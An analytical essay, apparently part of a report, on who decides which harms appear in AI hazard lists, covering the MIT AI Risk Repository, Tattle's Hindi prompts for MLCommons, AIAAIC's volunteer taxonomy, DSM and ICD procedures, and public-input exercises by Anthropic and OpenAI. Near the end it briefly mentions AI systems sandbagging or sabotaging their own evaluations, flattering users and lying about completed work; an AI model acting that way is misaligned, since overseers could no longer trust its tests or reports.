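The two columns rank the subjects differently. Toxic content has more entries than discrimination, but nearly twice as many documents mention discrimination. Entry counts depend on how finely list-writers divide a harm. Dividing toxic content into hate, profanity and gore adds three entries to the database, while listing "discrimination" adds one. The database's growth shows the same effect. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), nine frameworks added in April 2025 brought about 600 new categories, while nine added that December brought about 200. The share of documents is therefore a better measure of how widely list-writers recognise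 a harm.

### Whether frequent mention shows importance

How often a harm appears across lists is a weak guide to its importance, because list-writers copy one another. MLCommons' drafters read more than 25 earlier taxonomies, and Meta then adopted MLCommons' categories for its filter. A database that included all of these lists would count some choices several times.

The risks that most worried experts in one survey took up slightly less than an equal share of the lists. Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over several rounds for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. According to MIT Sloan, the five risks that the experts thought most likely to cause the most severe harm within five years were dangerous capabilities, competitive pressures, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, and false information. These five subjects made up about 17%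 of the entries in the April 2025 database, compared with 21% if all 24 subdomains had equal shares.

Competitive pressure is the largest gap, accounting for only 1% of the entries. It is hard for a company to include in its list because nobody can test a model for it and it concerns the company's own behaviour.

In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. The risks overlap, so the implied chance is lower, but the estimates are still unlikely to be precise. The ranking is probably more reliable than the probabilities. But the people who ranked the risks study AI, and a warehouse worker or a rejected loan applicant might rank them differently.

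### What a language model found in government documents

The MIT team also worked with CSET, the research centre behind the AGORA collection of AI laws and policies, to find out which risks governments write about. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had it rate more than 950 documents. An update in April 2026 raised the total to over 1,000.

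The MIT AI Risk Repository lists the five subjects that the fewest documents cover: AI welfare, risks from several AI systems interacting, the devaluation of human work and culture, concentration of power, and environmental harm. Security flaws, privacy, reliability and transparency are among the most common subjects.

The trial covered only six documents, so the rarer subjects may hardly have appeared in it. The researchers also found that the model tended to overstate coverage when a document used governance language. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Governance Map* warns against using the finding that "governance failure" was one of the most common subjects, because the model did not interpret the term well enough.

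This bias makes the bottom of the ranking more credible than the top. If a model that overstates coverage still finds very little on the environment, the gap is probably real. Franklin (2026) reached a similar result in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, which scores 21 laws and other governance measures from 0 to 3 on how well they address each of 29 risks. The average score was 0.64, and the measures left economic and societal risks almost entirely unaddressed. These scores are one author's judgements, but they do not depend on the MIT team's ratings.

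Other laws may cover harms that AI documents leave out. For example, competition law can limit concentrated power, and environmental law can apply to data centres. The collection also consists mostly of American documents, many of them proposals, so it is a poor guide to the rest of the world. Leaving out AI welfare, which concerns whether AI systems could themselves be harmed, is different because it is a judgement about whose interests count. Most legislators probably do not think AI systems can be harmed.

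### What a majority vote can hide

People may agree that a category belongs on a list but disagree about which answers fall under it, and a majority vote can hide this disagreement. For the data that trained AILuminate's evaluator, three people labelled each answer and the majority decided. Suppose one person in five would recognise an insult as a caste slur. The chance that at least two of three randomly chosen people recognise it is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or about 10%, so an answer containing it would pass about nine times in ten.

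### Hindi prompts by Indian experts

In 2024 MLCommons chose Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian group that builds datasets on online abuse, to write 2,000 Hindi prompts about hate and sex-related crimes. The project shows how much local knowledge can matter. Tattle's *AI Safety Benchmark Datasets in Hindi* (2024) describes six online workshops with 24 experts, including journalists, social workers and psychologists. Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor count 23 in *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026). The experts wrote about 42% of the prompts in full. Tattle's staff produced most of the rest, largely from stereotypes and sentence templates from the workshops.

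MLCommons also gave Tattle a sample of Hindi prompts from another supplier. The hate prompts read like translations from American English, and the Hindi was too formal. Several concerned prejudice against Black or Jewish people, who are not the main targets of abuse in India. Tattle's own hate prompts most often concerned religion (228), women (178), LGBTQIA+ people (135) and caste (131). The supplier's prompts on sex-related crimes were more relevant but missed many Indian practices, settings and relationships.

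Tattle gave no figures for this comparison and had an interest in showing that its method worked. But MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* accepts the main criticism and lists machine translation and a lay understanding of Indian culture as known limitations of its main suppliers. As a result, a model might refuse every translated prompt about Black people and earn a high grade in Hindi, yet readily produce abuse about caste.

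The experts found problems with the categories too. Marital rape is not an offence in India, so a strictly legal reading of "sex-related crimes" would leave it out. Tattle asked the experts to include any act that they believed was or should be a crime. In other cases, Indian law is stricter than MLCommons' rules. The rules allow factual information about crimes, but India forbids people to identify a rape victim or reveal the sex of a foetus. Some experts noted that chatbots answered prompts about self-harm or domestic violence with resources from other countries. Such answers pass the test but are of little use to someone in India.

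Tattle takes a feminist approach, and most of the experts had worked with it before. Only 14 of the hate prompts targeted men. Working with such a group is a sensible way to find harms that others have missed, but the group was not a cross-section of India, so the results can't show what Indians in general consider harmful.

The experts also had limited influence. They helped interpret two of the twelve categories but could not add another. Chandhiramowuli, who helped Tattle define the hazards, and colleagues describe unresolved questions about fair pay and contributors' rights over the data.

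### A taxonomy written by volunteers

AIAAIC, which keeps a public repository of incidents involving AI and other automated systems, let volunteers write the categories. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, report that more than 25 people answered an open call from June 2023. The volunteers met at least every two weeks and decided by rough consensus, which requires a group to consider objections but not to satisfy everyone.

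The volunteers surveyed about 50 people on how they used the repository and drew on human rights charters and more than 1,500 recorded incidents. Experts and members of the public reviewed drafts. The volunteers then classified the same incidents separately, compared their answers and revised definitions that had led to disagreements. The taxonomy has nine main categories and 69 subcategories.

This process was more open than the drafting of any company list, but an open call favours people with time and an existing interest. Of the paper's 16 authors, 12 listed European affiliations, and most worked at universities. Members of the public could comment, but the volunteers made the decisions.

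Starting from incidents keeps the taxonomy close to real damage but favours reported harms. The volunteers also deliberately limited themselves to near-term harms. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, its own ratings have a related problem because they miss harms that build up over many events, such as job losses.

### Unclear definitions and different values

When two people label an answer differently, the rule may be vague, one of them may lack information, or they may hold different values. MLCommons' rule on drug crimes is vague because it doesn't specify which country's law applies, and naming the country would settle most disagreements about it. A clearer rule would not help an annotator who has never heard a particular caste slur, so answers containing that slur need an annotator who knows it.

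A rule that covers only acts punished by local law would leave out marital rape where it is legal, while a rule that covers any sexual act without consent would include it. People can understand both rules perfectly and still disagree about which to adopt. That is a disagreement about values, which more precise wording cannot settle, so somebody has to choose and give reasons.

Researchers could separate these causes with an experiment. Suppose 100 people split 60 to 40 over whether an answer is hateful. If a clearer definition changes the split to 95 to 5, the old definition caused the disagreement. If the split stays the same even though everyone understands the rule and the language, different values are the likelier explanation. A difference in average scores between men and women would not prove that their values differ, because the two groups might use the rating scale differently.

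Tattle reported that MLCommons' definitions left "significant latitude for interpretation". Revising definitions until people agree, as AIAAIC's volunteers did, is a reasonable response to such vagueness. But a group can reach agreement by narrowing a category to cases nobody disputes, which would remove the contested harms from the list.

### One common list or many local ones

A common list lets buyers compare models and spares developers from running a different test in every country. It can also protect minorities from their own governments. A state that criminalises homosexuality might write a local list that treats support for a gay teenager as harmful.

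Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues (2026), in *ASTRA*, argue that India should have its own list because foreign standards overlook its languages, its large informal economy and its reliance on public digital services. They count lost benefits as a risk, as when a farming tool helps large farms but not smallholders with poor internet connections.

Aggarwal and colleagues write that caste bias is absent from Western taxonomies. This is too strong, since AIR 2024 includes caste among its 20 protected characteristics. But caste bias is harder to test for than to list. They point out that many Indians use initials to hide their caste, and a tester who did not know this could easily misread the data. Local lists also have gaps. Their list leaves out job losses and digital addiction because a new version of an AI system could not fix them.

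Tattle's experience suggests a compromise in which common definitions come with local prompts, examples and annotators. Its experts recommended basing the categories on the United Nations convention on discrimination against women rather than on Indian criminal law, and Tattle proposed tying hazards to global frameworks so that different regions would interpret them consistently. The compromise would deal with most problems of language and knowledge, but it would not settle disputes over values. AILuminate's common-denominator rule largely avoids those disputes by setting only a minimum.

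MLCommons is adapting its 12 categories to each region, instead of only translating them, for a new test that covers images as well as text. Its partners in this work, which include the Indian university IIT Madras, could make sure that the hate category covers caste slurs. But the 12 categories still do not include bias, so the test would not show whether a model gives worse advice to people from lower castes.

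## How the process compares with medicine and content moderation

Tattle's experts in India could not add a category to the MLCommons list, but anyone can propose a change to the DSM through the American Psychiatric Association's *Submit Proposals for Making Changes to DSM-5-TR*. A steering committee reviews the evidence, posts well-supported proposals for public comment and sends its recommendations to the association's trustees. The tables below compare this procedure with five others. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework represents the company frameworks because OpenAI has published explicit criteria for which dangers it tracks.

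| List | Who decides | Who appoints them | Rules on their interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSM | Trustees, advised by a steering committee | Members elect most trustees | The association vets the committee for conflicts |
| ICD | The World Health Assembly adopts new editions; WHO's expert network handles updates | Member states send delegates; WHO and national centres supply experts | WHO bars advisers with conflicts |
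| Meta's rules | Meta; the Oversight Board rules only on particular posts | Meta hires its staff; the Board selects its new members | Board members must avoid conflicts |
| MLCommons | A working group, by consensus | Members volunteer | Employers are public; no other rule is apparent |
| OpenAI's framework | The chief executive or a designee, overseen by the board | Company leaders choose the advisory group | None apparent in the framework |
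| EU Code | Thirteen chairs wrote the text | The European Commission | The chairs were independent experts; campaigners disputed the consultants' ties |

| List | Basis for a category | What outsiders can do | Revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSM | Data on validity, reliability and usefulness | Propose changes and comment | Continuous |
| ICD | Health data, clinical evidence and statistical needs | Propose changes and comment; governments vote on new editions | Minor ones yearly, major ones every five years |
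| Meta's rules | Meta's judgement | Appeal decisions on posts | Whenever Meta chooses |
| MLCommons | Wide illegality or heightened risk | Join the working group | 12 categories since December 2024 |
| OpenAI's framework | Five criteria | Advise if OpenAI asks | Two versions since December 2023 |
| EU Code | The AI Act's definition of systemic risk | Comment on drafts while the chairs were writing | No fixed cycle in the Act |

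An AI company may also have internal rules on conflicts of interest that it doesn't publish. Outsiders can't check whether anyone follows them.

### Asking for a new category

Anyone who proposes a substantive change to the DSM must submit data on its benefits and consider its possible harms. Neither OpenAI's five criteria nor MLCommons' three address the harm that a hazard category itself could cause. For example, a broad rule on sexual content might stop a chatbot from answering a teenager's questions about contraception.

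The DSM procedure is open but demanding. Prolonged grief disorder, a diagnosis for people whose grief stays disabling long after a death, took more than two and a half years from submission to final approval. At one point the steering committee was receiving so few proposals that it considered whether its requirements were too strict, though it thought a more likely reason was that clinicians didn't know the procedure existed. A patients' group would struggle to produce the necessary data without help from a sympathetic researcher.

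WHO hears from many more people. Its *ICD-11 Fact Sheet* (2026) counts more than 18,000 proposals from contributors in 99 countries, though many are probably small, since a proposal can be as minor as adding a synonym. Stanfill (2023) told a US advisory committee on health statistics that WHO's medical and scientific committee had made recommendations on 56 proposals that year, double its previous rate. WHO's *ICD-11 Reference Guide* lists five considerations for giving a condition its own category: how often it appears in health data, the clinical evidence, how much detail is useful, continuity with earlier editions, and the need to keep the list short.

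MLCommons is more open than either medical body in one respect, because newcomers can join the group that writes its list. The EU's drafters also published three drafts and took comments on them. But none of MLCommons, OpenAI and the EU appears to have a published procedure for outsiders to propose a category for a finished list and get a reasoned answer. Meta has to answer recommendations within 60 days, but only those from its Oversight Board.

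A right of appeal would not fill this gap. Facebook users, for example, can contest a decision but not the rule behind it. Under the AI Act, a developer can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, and a company that builds on a model can complain to the AI Office that the model's developer broke the law. Neither route would help a job applicant who wants discrimination added to the Code's four specified risks. Patients cannot appeal against the DSM either, but they can start the procedure for changing it.

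### Financial and intellectual interests

WHO (2025) requires members of its advisory groups to be free of "any real, potential or apparent conflicts of interest". It also publishes the names of proposed members for comment. WHO's *Public Notice and Comment* (2024) allowed two weeks for comments on the proposed members of a group on behavioural science. The conflict-of-interest rule presumably covers formal advisers on the ICD, but the network that maintains the classification is much larger. Stanfill puts it at about 300 people from some 70 countries.

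The American Psychiatric Association vets its steering committee by the standards it used for DSM-5-TR, which were not very strict. Davis, Diianni and colleagues found in *Undisclosed financial conflicts of interest in DSM-5-TR* that the 55 physicians with industry payments had received $14.2 million between 2016 and 2019, an average of about $258,000 each, though a few large payments could account for much of the total. Davis and colleagues recommend a presumption against anyone with such ties sitting on a panel. If no independent expert is available, people with ties could advise the panel but not vote.

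Separating advice from decisions would probably do more for AI than disclosure would. The affiliations of OpenAI's executives and of Peter Mattson, the Google employee who co-chairs the MLCommons working group, are already public. The EU came closest to this separation. Independent experts wrote the text and developers commented on it, although developers had better access to those experts. The main difficulty is that many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them. They could still explain what a test can measure without deciding whether the hazard belongs on the list.

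Allen Frances, who led the work on DSM-IV, told MDedge that financial conflicts matter less than experts' attachment to their own subject, because specialists in a diagnosis will always favour expanding it. Similarly, a biosecurity researcher may want an AI hazard list to include more biological threats, and a discrimination researcher may want it to include more kinds of bias. Disclosure forms would not remove these preferences, but on a panel with several specialities, each expert would at least have to persuade people who worry about other hazards.

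### Whether AI needs a different process

A disease normally enters the ICD after doctors have seen patients with it, whereas a list of AI hazards has to include some disasters that have never happened. This difference affects the evidence for a category much more than the procedure for choosing it. Without cases to count, the decision depends more on judgement, so it matters more who the judges are and what they stand to gain. The difference doesn't apply to discrimination, flattery or lies about completed work, which people have already observed.

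The need for secrecy is a better reason for a different process, because some test questions and results could help an attacker. But MLCommons publishes its categories while keeping most of its test prompts private, and companies can show sensitive results to outside reviewers or regulators in confidence. They could check whether a danger meets the company's criteria and publish their conclusion without the details. The reasons for dropping a danger and the interests of the people who decided can nearly always be public.

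The third difference is speed. Google published four versions of its framework in less than two years, while the American Psychiatric Association took longer than that to approve a single diagnosis. A company that discovers a new danger should not have to wait for a committee's next scheduled meeting to respond.

But most AI lists do not change that fast. AILuminate has had the same 12 categories for two years, and OpenAI has used the same version of its framework for 20 months. WHO, by contrast, updates the ICD every year. It adds new codes that would disrupt health statistics only in a larger update every five years, but it can move faster in an emergency, as when it activated a code for COVID-19 in early 2020. Makers of AI benchmarks could copy this schedule, revising the examples every year and the categories less often so that scores stay comparable. They could also add an urgent category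 at once, provided they review it later.

Speed can also make a list weaker. Meta rewrote its hateful conduct policy without consulting its own Oversight Board, and OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list without a public draft. A company could reasonably add a danger immediately but take comments before removing one. If the addition was a mistake, the company has wasted some testing, but a mistaken removal may lead it to release a dangerous model.

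### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked members of the public for their views, mostly about how a chatbot should behave rather than which dangers to test for. In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to let Americans write a constitution, a set of principles that a model uses to judge its own answers during training. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe a sample of 1,002 adults chosen to match the US population by age, gender, income and geography. They could not balance it by race because the survey company's tools did not track it. They also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data.

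Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. Each had to vote on at least 30 statements before proposing one, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after moderation. Software then sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and Huang and colleagues scored each statement by multiplying its support in the two groups:

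score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to be included. Suppose group A has twice as many people as group B. If 95% of A and 60% of B agree with a statement, 83% of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.57 and fails. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and passes.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process still involves a kind of majority rule. The formula protects a large group with distinctive views, since an ordinary majority is not enough, but it does little for a small minority. If 3% of each group object to a statement and everyone else agrees, the score is 0.94, however serious the objection. Wheelchair users or speakers of a rare language could easily be among that 3%.

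Anthropic's researchers also made choices that affected the result. They set the cut-off to include 95 distinct ideas because Anthropic's constitution had 95. They removed a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because rewriting a constitution cannot give a model the means to do that. About half the concepts in the public constitution matched those in Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and serving people with disabilities.

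Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. On a standard test, the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions, and it did about as well as the other at language and mathematics. The researchers could not directly measure whether either model followed its constitution, so they cannot be sure which principles caused the difference. The research had a smaller effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the research, encouraging respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. Anthropic made that decision without a vote by the participants.

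### OpenAI's grants and survey

OpenAI began in 2023, when its nonprofit gave ten teams $100,000 each to design experimental democratic procedures for setting rules for AI. It said the results would not bind the company. The teams used different samples and methods. One brought together more than 1,500 Americans to develop guidelines on how chatbots should handle medical advice, vaccines and wars. Participants discussed the issues online, experts and members of the public helped revise the drafts, and at least 75% of participants supported each final version. OpenAI's main change was to create a team to work on collecting public input.

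Two years later OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, and reported the results in *Collective alignment* (2025). All had to be able to read English. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. Participants did not read the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

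The 80% figure probably overstates support for the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences likely influenced how it read the document, so it may have agreed with participants for reasons unrelated to the text. OpenAI also chose the prompts, so participants had no chance to object to rules that the prompts didn't test.

OpenAI tried two methods of turning the disagreements into proposals, one automated and one led by a researcher. The researcher inferred that participants would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. Internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. They considered dangers that one person ranking one answer would not see, such as whether a more permissive rule could enable mass manipulation. This check was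 sensible, but it left the final decision entirely with the company, which did not ask participants whether the proposals reflected what they meant.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in this kind of work. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have put the dangers in its capability framework to a public vote. The American Psychiatric Association plans to go further than a survey for its next manual by inviting people who have lived with a diagnosis to sit on its committees and help write the descriptions, according to KVIA, a Texas television station. Tami Benton, a psychiatrist on the committee planning the new edition, told WBHM that earlier editions had not included enough voices.

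### What experts and the public can each judge

An obvious objection to public votes is that most people know little about nerve agents or how a model might sabotage its own evaluation. They may fear what they have seen in films and overlook a hazard with a dull name. If 1,000 voters had to choose between tracking "killer robots" and tracking "sandbagging", the result would be weak evidence of which was more dangerous. The screening in Anthropic's experiment suggests that this problem is real, since people unfamiliar with AI struggled even with questions about how a chatbot should behave.

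A common reply is that experts should estimate the risks and the public should judge which of them matter most. Suppose experts estimate that one hazard has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 100,000 people, while another will almost certainly kill 100 people a year. Both have an expected toll of 100 deaths a year. Laboratory work can't show whether a society should care more about the rare disaster or the steady loss, and a scientist's opinion on that question counts no more than anyone else's. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) applies a similar division of labour to chatbots' answers on mental health, with members of the public setting the objectives and experts writing rules to meet them.

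The division between experts and voters is imperfect because experts who estimate "severe harm" have already decided whether to count lost jobs, humiliation or only deaths. Their estimates can also be wrong, which would mislead voters who rely on them. The best safeguard is to show the public estimates from several experts, including where they disagree, and to let participants add harms the experts left out.

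The question put to the public also has to include trade-offs. OpenAI's participants judged each kind of behaviour in isolation, so they could approve of erotica, for example, without considering children's safety. Huang and colleagues likewise left the model to settle conflicts between the public's principles. A better exercise would give people the experts' estimates and a fixed number of testing days, say 100, to divide among ten hazards. Someone who wanted 40 days for biological weapons would have to leave fewer for fraud, discrimination or other hazards.

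A company could run such an exercise and still keep the final decision, since it is legally responsible for its models and may know things it cannot publish. It could promise to explain its reasons whenever it leaves a hazard off its list against the participants' advice, much as Meta must when it rejects a recommendation from the Oversight Board.
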